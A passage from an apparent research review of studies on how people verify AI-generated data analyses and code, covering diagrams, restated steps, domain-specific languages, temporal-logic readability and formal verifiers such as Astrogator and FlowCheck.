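People correctly judged 67 per cent of the faulty analyses with the diagram and 58 per cent with the commented code. The whole gain comes from the task with the sorting error. Without that task, people were right in 19 of 30 cases with each display. They rarely rejected a correct analysis with either display, so the diagram did not make them more suspicious in general.

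The sorting error also suggests that the useful part of the display may have been quick access to the data, which a tool could also provide beside ordinary code. A program that sorts numbers as text compares them one character at a time, so it puts 9,000 after 10,000 because 9 comes after 1. The wrong order is easy to see in the sorted table, but the box for the operation would still just be labeled "sort". Xie and colleagues attribute the high success rate to how easily participants could open the table.

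Four of the six errors were omissions, and for these the diagram made no overall difference. People made 14 of 24 judgments correctly in both versions. In one task, the user wanted the ten employees with the highest current salaries, and the code failed to exclude those on leave. Neither the diagram nor the code showed that a filter was missing, so the reader had to remember the word "currently" and ask what it implied. Virk and Liu's business users, who read prose and had no technical training, had the same trouble with missing steps.

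The diagram did not save time either. Across the ten tasks, people took an average of 141 seconds with it and 136 without. They were much faster with the diagram on the sorting error but slower on some other tasks, partly because some people studied the diagram and then read the code as well.

Participants nevertheless reported far lower mental demand with WaitGPT, and ten of the 12 were more confident that the result was correct. Since they judged nearly the same number of analyses correctly, better checking did not justify most of that extra confidence. The lower effort may still be useful if it leads people to check more often in everyday work, but a laboratory study in which everyone has to check cannot show this.

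The results give rough values for the earlier model of unnoticed errors. If *d* is 58 per cent with commented code and *d′* is 67 per cent with the diagram, and 30 in every 100 analyses are wrong, the diagram prevents two or three unnoticed errors per 100 analyses. That benefit disappears if the diagram misrepresents the code about that often. One participant asked what would happen if the error lay in a detail that the diagram left out. This could happen because WaitGPT labels some custom calculations only as a "lambda function", without showing what they do.

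The sample is also too small to rule out a larger benefit or no benefit. The whole measured gain came from one kind of error, sorting numbers as text, which newer models probably make less often.

Bai, Huang and Li demonstrate BobFlow, a system in which the analyst and the AI agent work on a data-flow diagram instead of a script. They argue that scripts let people inspect the steps but still burden them with low-level code details.

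### Restating the code in words the user can reuse

The spreadsheet system of Liu and colleagues translates generated Python into numbered English steps. Its main purpose was to teach people, by example, how to phrase requests that the model would carry out correctly.

The researchers tested it on 24 spreadsheet users, most of whom had some experience with formulas or programming. Half used the system with the restated steps, and half used a version that instead gave general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into parts and specifying whether the answer should be a number or a new column. Neither group saw the code, so the study doesn't compare the restated steps with code.

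One task was to find out how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. When participants asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, the model sometimes counted the games played in the city. The restated steps made this visible:

```
1. select rows where column Host City is New Orleans
2. select column Winner
3. count
```

A participant could fix the request by changing the first step to `select rows where column Winner is New Orleans Saints`. One participant with this version, who would have seen only a number without the steps, said the words "Host City" had immediately revealed the problem.

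The steps made no difference on the study's measures of success. Everyone in both groups completed all three tasks. Those with the steps took 33 minutes on average and the others 28, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Both groups made a similar number of attempts. Since nobody failed, the tasks were too easy to show whether the steps prevent errors that people would otherwise miss. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, so participants could check many results by eye.

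The two groups made their corrections differently. People who saw the restated steps were more likely to recognise that the model had done part of the job and to build on it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with seven times in the other group. This mattered most in a task of finding houses that met three conditions, because the model often applied only one or two. People without the steps tended to discard such partial answers and rephrase the whole request. Recognising a partial answer is a form of understanding the output, but in this study it did not make people faster or more successful.

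In interviews, participants said the steps increased their trust in the results and their confidence in steering the system. Standard questionnaires on usability and mental effort showed no significant difference between the groups. The evidence for greater trust and control therefore comes from interviews with people who had the steps. Kazemitabaar and colleagues, by contrast, had all their participants rate every system on the same scale.

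When Liu and colleagues sent the restated steps back to the model as a request, without changing them, the new code gave the same output about 85 per cent of the time. Because the output sometimes differed, someone who corrected one step could find that another part of the answer had changed as well.

### Analyses that run for a long time

In all of these studies, a person asked for one analysis and then checked it. Newer agents can investigate several questions at once and use the findings to choose the next ones. An analyst may end up with dozens of findings, each with its own code, and a final report that mentions only some of them.

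*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for watching and redirecting an AI agent while it analyses data. Its main display is a timeline, where each line of inquiry appears first as a card stating the plan and later as a card summarising what the agent found. Symbols mark individual findings, and clicking on one opens the chart, code and output behind it. Lines across the display represent columns of the dataset, so an analyst can see which plans and findings used the same data.

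In AdaLens, the analyst can pause, rewrite or stop a plan, or add a new one. They can also select a finding and tell the agent to focus on it, ignore it or explain it further. AdaLens turns the selection into a written instruction, which the analyst can edit before sending.

In one case study, a social media analyst wanted to understand a column called `hot_degree` in a Twitter dataset. The agent proposed two plans, one for numerical columns and one for categorical and yes-or-no columns. The analyst paused both, stopped the second, and let the first continue. Following that plan, the agent found that `hot_degree` was most strongly related to an account's number of posts, and next to its numbers of media items and followers. The analyst asked for a formula based on those three columns, and the agent produced one that accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in `hot_degree`.

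The case study shows how a person can direct an analysis through its plans, but not whether they can tell a good analysis from a bad one. The analyst stopped the plan for categories before it produced any results, so nobody knows what they would have been. The formula was plausible and fitted the data well, but the case study does not compare it with how the metric was actually calculated.

In the user study, 12 students spent 15 minutes on set tasks and 10 minutes exploring freely. Nine completed the set tasks from the written instructions alone. The students gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. All thought it would support long analyses better than chat alone, but they were comparing it with chat from memory because they did not use a chat system in the study. The researchers did not plant errors or count how many students noticed them, so the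 study provides no estimate of *d′*.

There is some evidence that people used the display to inspect the agent's work. During free exploration, 11 of the 12 participants returned to earlier findings unprompted and looked at the data or evidence behind them. This is encouraging because the display can only help people who use it. But several participants also said that seeing the process increased their trust or confidence, and the WaitGPT results give good reason to ask whether their accuracy would have increased too.

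The display may also become harder to follow in longer analyses. One of the two experts in the case studies said it was easy "to get lost in the middle" when related findings were far apart on the timeline. Two students said they could steer the agent well only if they kept up with what it was doing. The sessions lasted about an hour at most, and an agent working overnight would leave far more to review.

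### Does reviewing the plan prevent mistakes?

An analyst who is too busy to follow an agent's work might approve its plan at the start and leave it to carry out the rest. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a controlled study of agents for everyday tasks, shows how this can go wrong. The study varied whether users took part in planning and in carrying out the plan.

In one task, the agent's plan omitted something, and people who could not edit the plan ended up with a transaction missing. Because the mistake was in the plan, a user could in principle have corrected it before the agent acted. In a task about choosing a travel itinerary, the plan was correct and included a step to select one of the suggested itineraries. But when the agent carried out this step by itself, it was likely to pick one that did not match the request.

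Taking part in the execution made people significantly more accurate only in the itinerary task. That was the task in which the agent made a wrong choice for them to correct, and they could correct it only by carefully comparing the itinerary with the original request. Reviewing the plan would not have helped, because "select an itinerary" fits both the right choice and the wrong one.

A plan for data analysis can also be sensible but leave out a choice that affects the result. With a plan to "remove outliers, then compare average sales by region", the result depends on which values the agent treats as outliers. For an analyst to catch a mistake in that choice before the code runs, the plan has to include the threshold, such as `exclude: orders above $10,000`. An analyst who checks afterwards needs to see which orders the agent removed.

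## Are declarative notations easier to read than ordinary code?

Most of the analysts and business users in these studies read English sentences or diagrams. Reading a specification or a query takes more skill, because the reader has to know exactly what its words and symbols mean. Researchers have tested such notations on people since long before language models could write code, and have found that people usually understand a program better in a language built for its subject than in a general programming language. But people do badly when they have to decide whether a logical rule prevents every bad outcome, even when the rule is in English.

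### Languages built for one subject

A domain-specific language covers a single subject, such as screen layouts or data pipelines, and borrows its vocabulary. A general-purpose language, such as Python or C#, can do the same job with a library, which is a collection of ready-made functions. In a language for drawing graphs, a chain of approvals might look like this:

```
digraph { request -> manager -> finance }
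```

With a Python library (invented here), it might take six lines:

```python
g = Graph(directed=True)
a = g.add_node("request")
b = g.add_node("manager")
c = g.add_node("finance")
g.add_edge(a, b)
g.add_edge(b, c)
```

Both versions contain the same information, but a reader of the second has to remember what `a`, `b` and `c` stand for.

Kosar, Oliveira and colleagues (2010) compared XAML, a declarative language for laying out windows and buttons, with C# and its Forms library. People answered questions about the programs better when they read XAML. *Program comprehension of domain-specific and general-purpose languages* (Kosar, Mernik and Carver, 2012) reports three experiments, on user interfaces, descriptions of graphs, and feature diagrams (charts of the options a product can have). Developers were more accurate and more efficient with the domain-specific languages than with the general-purpose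 ones.

In those experiments, people read programs on paper, and each person used both kinds of language. In a 2018 replication, participants worked in a programming editor, which might have made up for some of the difficulty of the general-purpose code, and each used only one kind of language. Those using the domain-specific languages still did better. Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *Program Comprehension of Domain-Specific and General-Purpose Languages*, points out that the participants were new to these languages, so the results may understate the benefit for regular users. Wilson also wants a comparison of well-designed and badly designed languages, since many badly designed ones exist.

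### How large is the advantage?

A more recent experiment gives a clear measure of the effect, on a task close to data analysis. Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle (2025), in *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?*, tested 57 master's students, most of whom were studying data science, artificial intelligence or computer science. Each student read two data pipelines, one in Python with the Pandas library and one in Jayvee, a language for data pipelines that the researchers' own group develops. A Jayvee program starts with an overview of its steps, joined by arrows, and then defines each step in a separate block:

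```
CarDataCSVExtractor
  -> CarDataInterpreter
  -> CarDataSQLiteLoader;
```

For each pipeline, the students chose the steps it contained from a list and put them in order. An answer counted as correct only if it had exactly the right steps in the right order.

| | Jayvee | Python with Pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 41 of 57 | 22 of 57 |
| Median time | 252 s | 234 s |
| Median difficulty (1 = very easy, 5 = very hard) | 2 | 2 |

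Twenty-four students answered correctly only with Jayvee and five only with Python, an odds ratio of 4.8 (p < 0.001). The students therefore understood Jayvee much better, but the differences in time and perceived difficulty were not statistically significant. The reverse happened with WaitGPT's diagrams, where people felt less strain but judged hardly any more analyses correctly.

Familiarity does not explain the result. At the start of their course, the students rated their own experience at a median of 4 out of 5 for Python and 1 for Jayvee. By the end, the median for Jayvee had risen only to 3.

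The readers' mistakes suggest a better explanation. In the first pipeline, 13 of 28 Python readers missed the step that selected some of the columns, compared with 2 of 29 Jayvee readers. The Python code selected the columns with a list of names in square brackets, on a line that also set the data types. In the second pipeline, four Python readers and no Jayvee readers missed the step that downloaded a file. Pandas uses the same command, `read_csv`, for local and online files, so only the address shows the difference. Jayvee has a separate block for each.

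Jayvee therefore helped by giving each action its own name and place. This does not make it declarative in the strict sense, because a Jayvee program still lists its steps in order. An ordinary Python program with one well-named function per step might have some of the same benefit, but the experiment did not test one.

The task also suited Jayvee, because students had to reconstruct a program's list of steps, and a Jayvee program begins with such a list. They had to work out what each program did, but not whether it did the right thing. Even on this easier task, 16 of the 57 students got the Jayvee pipeline wrong.

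Most people in these experiments were students or developers. Heltweg and colleagues also describe an earlier study of ecologists with moderate programming experience, who worked faster and more accurately with a language for ecosystem simulations than with C++. That is encouraging for experts who don't program for a living, but C++ is unusually demanding, so the advantage might be smaller over an easier language.

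### Does it help to leave out the steps?

The Kosar experiments did not isolate the effect of declarative notation, because XAML is more declarative than C# but also has a narrower vocabulary and a different layout. Welty and Stemple (1981), in *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, came closer by comparing SQL with TABLET, a query language in which the user specifies operations in order. The two languages worked on the same kind of database, scored similarly on a standard measure of program complexity, and differed only in features related to the order of steps.

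In two experiments, people learned one of two query languages and wrote queries in it. Those who used TABLET, the more procedural language, did better on the difficult queries.

This result concerns writing, whereas a person checking a model's output mainly reads. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a notation becomes easier just because it leaves out the steps. The shop's query for German customers shows one possible reason. SQL puts the sum in the first line, although the database has to match the orders with customers and apply the filter before it can add anything up. STEPS, the query tool that Tian and colleagues built, instead explains the clauses in the order the database runs them. People may find a calculation easier to follow as a sequence, even if they would rather not read the code that carries it out.

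### What does a logical rule allow?

A pipeline or a query describes one computation, while a rule in formal logic describes a set of acceptable behaviours, and a person who approves the rule approves all of them.

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about how things change over time, which engineers use for robots and vehicles. Suppose a blue player on a grid has to fetch a flag and bring it home without coming too close to a red player, who stands still. Someone proposes this rule (an invented example, in simplified notation):

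```
G[0,30] (distance to red > 1)  and  F[0,30] (at flag)
```

`G` means "always" and `F` means "eventually", and the brackets give the time steps to which each applies. The rule requires blue to stay more than one square from red at every step from 0 to 30, and to be at the flag at some step in that period. Each half is easy to put into words. But the rule does not guarantee a win, because blue could walk to the flag and stay there. A second attempt adds the journey home:

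```
G[0,30] (distance to red > 1)  and  F[0,30] (at flag and F[0,30] (at home))
```

The times in the inner brackets start from the moment blue reaches the flag. Blue could therefore take the flag at step 25 and get home at step 45. The safety condition ends at step 30, so blue could run into red at step 40 without breaking the rule. Extending the first bracket to `[0,60]` fixes this.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on rules of this kind, some from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such logics. After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 combinations of a rule and a starting position in a game of capture the flag. A rule was valid if every plan it allowed would win, and invalid if no plan could satisfy it or if some plan that satisfied it could lose. Participants earned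 extra money for correct answers.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

People were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Such a plan is easy to imagine for the first rule above, because a sensible player who reaches the flag will take it home. To see the flaw, a reader has to imagine a player doing something foolish that the rule permits.

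This bias is especially harmful for checking, since people read specifications to catch the bad ones. People were only negligibly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (an effect size of 0.09, where 0.2 usually counts as small). The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. People with greater familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

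### Would plain English solve the problem?

Siu and colleagues showed some of the rules as raw formulas, some as decision trees, and some as indented English text with one condition per line. People preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the main obstacle. Even in English, someone reading "At some step from 0 to 30, blue is at the flag" still has to work out what blue might do afterwards.

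Some designers try to make formal layers easier to read by wording them more like English, as Astrogator does with the queries it uses to verify Ansible code. This wording may help people understand each condition, but they also need to notice any conditions that are missing.

This experiment did not compare logic with ordinary code. People might have done just as badly, or worse, with a program that controlled the blue player. The result therefore shows that people cannot rely on reading logic to catch unsafe rules, but not that logic is harder to read than code.

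Researchers have often assumed that people can understand temporal logic specifications. Siu and colleagues searched for papers published between 2012 and 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25 that made this claim. None had tested it on anyone other than its own authors. Nobody has tested whether people can read what-if specifications either, although their short named fields are much simpler than temporal logic rules.

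### Misreading by trained people

The capture-the-flag players were mostly beginners, but training does not remove the difficulty. Some of the oldest evidence comes from 1990s studies of Z, a notation that uses set theory and logic to describe what a program stores and what each of its operations may change. In these studies, which Siu and colleagues summarise, Rick Vinter and others found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning.

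One such habit is matching bias, the tendency to check cases that share words with the rule. Suppose a company has the rule "if an order is urgent, it ships today". To find violations, a manager needs to check urgent orders and orders that did not ship today. Many people would instead check orders that did ship today, because the rule mentions them, even though those orders cannot break it. The participants were also more likely to reason informally when a specification referred to real things, as almost every business specification does. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

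A later study reached a more optimistic conclusion. Students on a specification course interpreted Z symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent, and incomplete operations 63 per cent. But they scored lower when they had to work out what an operation left open than when they had to recognise a symbol.

The most detailed study of misreadings, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), concerns linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic in the flag game. The project began after two of its members heard a talk on robot planning that introduced the logic with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team surveyed students on a university logic course over several years, along with 29 researchers who had used the logic before.

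The word "until" caused particular trouble. Several questions concerned a panel of coloured lights, with rules such as this:

```
Red until Green
```

The rule has two parts: green must come on at some point, and red must be on at every step before that. Consider two sequences:

```
red, red, red, green            satisfies the rule
red, red, red, red, forever     breaks the rule, because green never comes on
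```

Many people thought the second sequence was acceptable. About half of the 57 students in one round of the survey made this mistake when they translated formulas into English, as did 9 of the 11 in a later round. Their reading is reasonable in everyday English, where a manager who says "keep the old server running until the new one is ready" isn't promising that the new one will ever be ready. In the logic, the same sentence means that the new server will eventually be ready.

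These students used a version of the notation that writes "always", "eventually" and "until" as ordinary words. Familiar vocabulary can therefore mislead people when its exact meaning differs from the everyday one. Students also misunderstood the operator `after`, which refers to the next step, but the problem seemed to ease when the course renamed it `next_state`.

Greenman and colleagues also found that people made fewer mistakes translating formulas into English than English into formulas. Students made mistakes in about a quarter of their translations into English and 47 per cent of their translations into formulas. For the researchers, the figures were 15 and 28 per cent. If a language model writes the formula, the person checking it has the easier translation to do. But these formulas were short, and putting one into words is less demanding than deciding whether it rules out every failure.

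### Local statements and open-ended rules

Together, the experiments suggest that the kind of judgement readers have to make matters more than whether the notation is declarative. Readers do fairly well when they can understand a line by itself and it uses a word they know in its usual sense. Examples include the Jayvee block for downloading a file and, in a what-if specification, `scope: US`, which an analyst can compare directly with the question.

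Readers do badly when they have to consider everything a statement permits. The line `constraint: everything else fixed` looks as short and familiar as `scope: US`, but in the marketing example it had two defensible readings that gave different profits. A specification can contain both sorts of line, and readers can't tell from their appearance which ones need more thought.

The evidence for this distinction is indirect. The studies used different people, notations and tasks, and nobody has asked the same readers both kinds of question about one specification and compared their scores with those for the equivalent code. The drop from 89 to 63 per cent in the Z study comes closest to a comparison within one notation. The distinction also fits Virk and Liu's findings on data analyses, where business users objected to what a description stated more readily than they noticed what it left out.

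### Can people judge examples instead?

Showing people particular cases might help if they struggle to imagine everything a rule permits. Siu and colleagues recommended testing this, and Siu later did so with four other researchers in a paper also titled *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 55 people, again mostly from the general public. Each participant judged whether each of ten rules guaranteed that a player would reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent.

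One group judged the rules without further help. A second group had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the rule before answering "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but software told them whether each route satisfied the rule.

| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 62% |
| Drew examples | 66% |
| Drew examples, with feedback | 67% |

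The differences between the three groups were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.45). All three beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, but they got about a third of the rules wrong. The scores are higher than the 45 per cent in the first study partly because that study had three possible answers.

The exercise may have failed because people had to think of the examples themselves. In the flag game, someone who believed the first rule was valid could easily draw three routes that brought the flag home, but a fourth route could still lose. Blue stays at the flag in the route that exposes the flaw, and a person will draw that route only if they already suspect the flaw. The third group's score may also be slightly too low, because people who gave up after failing to draw a suitable route were marked wrong.

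TiCoder and the query tool by Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by finding revealing cases for the user, where candidate programs or queries disagree. Neither deals with rules about sequences of events.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, apply the idea to temporal logic. Their program asks the user to judge sequences of events rather than formulas. It starts with all formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples labelled so far, and takes one of the smallest as its current guess. It then picks a rival formula, finds a sequence that one formula accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. The answer eliminates every formula that disagrees with it, including one of these two. The program repeats this until no sequence can distinguish its guess from any other remaining formula.

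Their example is a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between. At one point, the program's guess requires only that a delivery come at some point after every pickup. It compares this with the correct rule and shows the user a case where they differ:

```
pickup, pickup, deliver
```

The user rejects the sequence, so the program replaces its guess with the correct rule. It needs 16 labelled sequences in all, including the two it started with. The user never has to understand a formula or think of the case where the robot picks up two objects in a row.

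Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When it compared its guess with every rival formula, it found the target or an equivalent every time. It needed about 16 labels on average when it could use any sequence of events, and between 12 and 13 when limited to sequences possible in a simulated environment, such as a taxi service or an office.

The experiments also show why the choice of examples matters. When the program compared its guess with only three alternatives at a time, it sometimes stopped too early with a wrong formula. Roy and Huang checked whether random examples would expose the error. In the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21. A person who watched a robot perform 60 random tasks correctly could easily approve the wrong rule. The undetected formulas gave different results from the right ones in at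 most 0.2 per cent of random runs. That error rate might be tolerable for a delivery robot but not for a rule meant to prevent rare accidents.

No people took part in the study. A program that knew the target formula labelled every sequence correctly, and Roy and Huang leave a study with human users and unreliable labels to future work. The method permanently discards any formula that conflicts with a label, so one wrong label would prevent it from returning the rule the person wanted. If a person labelled each sequence correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, they would have only a 44 per cent chance of getting all 16 right.

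The method also accepts hints in plain language, such as a statement that something required is missing. Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16 per cent. But when the program used incorrect hints to narrow its search, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 54 and 74 per cent. The program also had the target's approximate size. The formulas were small, with at most seven parts, while the capture-the-flag rules contained 17 to 49 symbols.

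Asking people about their request can also spare them from reading the formula. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for vague or ambiguous wording, asks the user about it, and has a language model write the formula once the wording is clear. In human evaluations, more than 93 per cent of its questions were effective.

Good questions do not guarantee a good formula, however, as the paper's own main example shows. A user wants one signal, x2, to decrease for 30 seconds if another, x1, exceeds 0.2 at some point between seconds 10 and 150. The system asks how much x2 should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when x1 first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is this:

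```
F[10,150] (x1 > 0.2)  ->  G[0,30] (x2 < 0.5)
```

The paper defines both brackets as counting time from the start of the run. If x1 first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the user wants x2 to fall between seconds 100 and 130, but the formula restricts x2 between seconds 0 and 30. The formula also requires x2 to be below 0.5, when the user asked for a decrease of 0.5. This error is similar to the confusion of "increase by" with "set to" in the what-if specifications. The user answered both questions clearly, but would have to read the formula to discover that it leaves out one answer and misstates the other.

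## Does the code do what the layer says?

A clinic keeps a list of room bookings and wants a program that merges the overlapping ones, so that staff can see when a room is free. A language model writes the program, which starts by sorting the bookings:

```python
bookings.sort(key=lambda b: b[1])    # b[0] is the start time, b[1] the end time
```

The rest of the program works only if the bookings are sorted by start time. Suppose there are two bookings for the same room, one from 10:00 to 11:00 and one from 9:00 to 15:00. If they are sorted by end time instead, the shorter booking comes first, and the program merges the two into a block from 10:00 to 15:00. The room then looks free from 9:00 to 10:00.

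If the clinic asks for an explanation, the model may write "sorts the bookings, then merges any that overlap", which is true of both this program and a correct one. It may also write "sorts the bookings by start time", which is false of this program but describes the one it should have written. The way a model produces a summary doesn't rule out either sentence. The fault is adapted from *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, where the program merges ranges of numbers instead of bookings.

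A model's own summary is the loosest of four ways to tie a readable layer to code:

| Tie | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed compiler turns the layer into code | The same layer always gives the same program | The compiler has a bug, or the layer is wrong |
| A verifier proves that generated code satisfies the layer | The code meets every condition in the layer | The code does something harmful that the layer leaves open |
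| Fixed rules translate the code into text | The text follows the code, including its mistakes | The reader overlooks the mistake |
| The model summarises its own code | Nothing | The summary omits or misstates what the code does |

### Compiling the layer

With a fixed compiler, such as the one for what-if questions, the main risk is that a compiler bug makes the code differ from the layer. A proof about the compiler can reduce that risk. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents read the written standards for internet messages and produce a formal description of each message format. A tool called EverParse then compiles the description into a parser, the code that reads incoming messages, and guarantees that the parser follows the description. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats.

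In this arrangement, the code cannot differ from the specification. Any error in a parser comes from the agents misunderstanding the standard, so a reviewer can compare the specification with the standard and ignore the C or Rust code. The drawback is that a compiler can produce only the kinds of program its designers planned for. For example, the specification language may have no way to express a clinic's unusual booking rule.

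### Proving that generated code meets the layer

A proof leaves the model free to write the code and checks the result. Astrogator, the verifier for the computer-configuration language Ansible, comes from *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. One of its test tasks was to install numpy, a Python library, on computers that run either the Debian or the Red Hat family of operating systems. The formal query is close to English:

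```
if os is Debian based or os is RedHat based then install numpy
```

Many of the generated programs did something like this (simplified):

```yaml
- name: Install numpy
  ansible.builtin.pip:
    name: numpy
```

The program looks like a direct translation of the query, but it fails on Debian, which doesn't let the installer `pip` add libraries system-wide. Debian needs a different installer and the package name `python3-numpy`. A user could not be expected to know this, so Astrogator has a hand-written knowledge base that links "numpy" to the right package on each system.

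To compare the query with the program, Astrogator translates both into a small language for describing changes to a computer, such as creating a file or adding a user. It then works out what each would do from every relevant starting state, and accepts the program if it makes all the changes that the query requires. All 60 programs that the models wrote for the numpy task were wrong, and Astrogator rejected them all.

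The researchers use sets to define what such a proof establishes:

- *U* is the set of programs that the user would accept.
- *s* is the query that the user has confirmed.
- ⟦*s*⟧ is the set of all programs that satisfy *s*.
- *p* is the program that the model has written.

The user needs *p* to be in *U*, but no software can test that, because *U* exists only in the user's head. The proof shows only that *p* is in ⟦*s*⟧. If the query is accurate but incomplete, ⟦*s*⟧ contains other programs as well as everything in *U*, so *p* may not be in *U*.

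Another test task shows the gap. The request was to restart a Debian computer if it needed restarting, and the query was this:

```
if os is Debian and reboot required then reboot
```

Three of the generated programs always restarted the computer. They are in ⟦*s*⟧, because the query covers only the case where a restart is required, but they are not in *U*, because nobody wants a server to restart for no reason. A person who reads the query will probably assume the missing half ("and otherwise leave it alone") and confirm the query. The researchers suggest building that assumption into the language, so that an action under "if" would be forbidden in all other cases.

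Six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. The researchers ran the programs on virtual machines to find out which were correct, then compared the results with Astrogator's decisions:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 | 57 |
| Wrong programs | 70 | 856 |

Astrogator verified 83 per cent of the correct programs and rejected 92 per cent of the wrong ones. A user would care more about how far to trust an accepted program. Of the 347 that Astrogator accepted, 80 per cent were correct, compared with 27 per cent of all the programs, but one in five was still wrong.

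Most of those failures came from a single request to copy `/scratch/file.txt` to `/home/user/data.txt`. Ansible runs on one computer, the controller, and configures others remotely. The researchers wanted the file copied from one place to another on the remote computer, but the models wrote programs that copied it from the controller. Astrogator accepted 49 of these programs because the result would be right if both computers held the same file. Excluding this task, 93 per cent of the accepted programs were correct.

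Astrogator can list assumptions of this kind, along with any extra actions the program takes, for the user to approve or reject. The experiment skipped that step and accepted every program that satisfied its query. The 80 per cent figure could therefore rise if users read the list carefully.

Nobody has tested whether they would. The researchers wrote all 21 queries by hand, and no users took part. In the intended system, a language model would write the query and the user would confirm it, which means noticing, for example, the difference between these two:

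```
delete directory at /home/mydata/web
delete files in /home/mydata/web
```

That looks manageable. Noticing what a query leaves unspecified is harder. The people who judged rules in the capture-the-flag game also found it harder to notice what the rules left unspecified, even when the rules were in English.

Wrongly rejected programs matter less, because the system can have the model generate another. Some were rejected for trivial reasons, such as an otherwise valid web address that did not end in `.git`.

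### Checking where the data goes

A full proof requires a formal model of everything the code might do. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simpler property that people can express by pointing at a web page. The system is for "vibe coders", who build an application by describing it to a model and judge the result by using it.

Their example is a shop with a box for discount codes. When a customer enters a valid code and clicks "Apply", the page displays "Discount applied!" and calculates the lower price, but it neither shows the new total nor saves it. To catch this, the user clicks on the button, the box and the total, and FlowCheck records a constraint:

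```
P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1
```

The constraint requires every click on the button to write a new total that depends on the code in the box. Fixed queries then search all the paths through the program for one that breaks the constraint. The user doesn't have to read the constraint in this form, because FlowCheck also draws it as a line on the page from the button to the total.

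Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four applications, and FlowCheck caught all of them with no false alarms. Three language models checked the same code for bugs, and the best found 26 of the 30. The comparison favours FlowCheck because it had a list of the expected behaviours, while the models had at most a list of features and general advice on what to check. The researchers also designed the faults to break constraints that FlowCheck can express. It could fully check only 11 of the 23 failures in the faulty applications they had collected earlier.

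FlowCheck establishes where a value comes from, but not whether the calculation is right. If the shop charged customers 20 per cent of the price instead of taking 20 per cent off, the total would still depend on the discount code, and the constraint would hold. Vir and colleagues plan a user study but have not yet run it.

### Translating the code into text by rule

A compiler and a proof both start from a specification, so they can only be as complete as that specification. But text translated from the finished code includes choices that the user never thought of, because the model had to make them to write the program.

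In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) first asked how many bugs such a text would expose. They had two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, write Python programs for 148 difficult tasks, and translated each program into structured English. Two experienced programmers then judged whether each bug was visible in the English.

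The programmers found that 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs (about 82 per cent) and 169 of Claude's 203 (about 83 per cent) were visible. To see most of these, a reader would need only the faulty line and a few lines around it. But the programmers already had the failed tests and the error messages, so the figures are an upper limit on how many bugs a reader might notice without being told that one was there.

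Underspecified requests caused 43.6 to 46.7 per cent of the visible bugs. The model had filled a gap in the request with a reasonable guess. Its code might drop records that the user wanted to keep, or return a default value where the user expected an error message. A proof that the code matches the user's request cannot catch these bugs, because the request does not specify what the code should do in these cases. A text that states the model's guess at least gives the user a chance to object.

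Yuan and colleagues built a system around this text. The name "verifiable literate programming" refers to an older practice, literate programming, in which programmers write code together with an explanation for human readers. Their system works like this:

1. A model writes a Python program from the request. For complicated functions, it also writes properties that the result should have, such as that a sorted list contains the same items as the original.
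2. Fixed rules translate the program into English, with lines such as "For each document in document_collection, extract keywords from document".
3. A model splits the request into separate requirements, links each one to the lines of text that seem to carry it out, and looks for mismatches. These include missing steps, steps that nobody requested, wrong values and points that the request leaves open.
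4. The user sees the suspicious lines, with a question about each. They can accept the suggested change, keep the text as it is or write a comment.
5. A model changes the code to match the answers, the rules translate it again, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.
6. A model checks that the program uses its libraries properly. A separate tool searches for inputs that would break the properties from step 1.

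For example, a user might ask for a program that combines two scores but not give a formula. If the text contains `(A + B) / 2`, the system asks whether the user wants the average.

Fixed rules can translate loops, conditions and arithmetic, but a literal translation of some expressions, such as sorting keys, would be as hard to read as the code. For these, a model writes a short phrase, while the rules preserve the inputs, the output and the order of steps. The mistake in the clinic's program is in a sorting key, so a reader could spot it if the model wrote "sort the bookings by end time" but not if it wrote only "sort the bookings". Yuan and colleagues did not separately test how faithful the text was to the code because, they say, fixed rules produce most of it.

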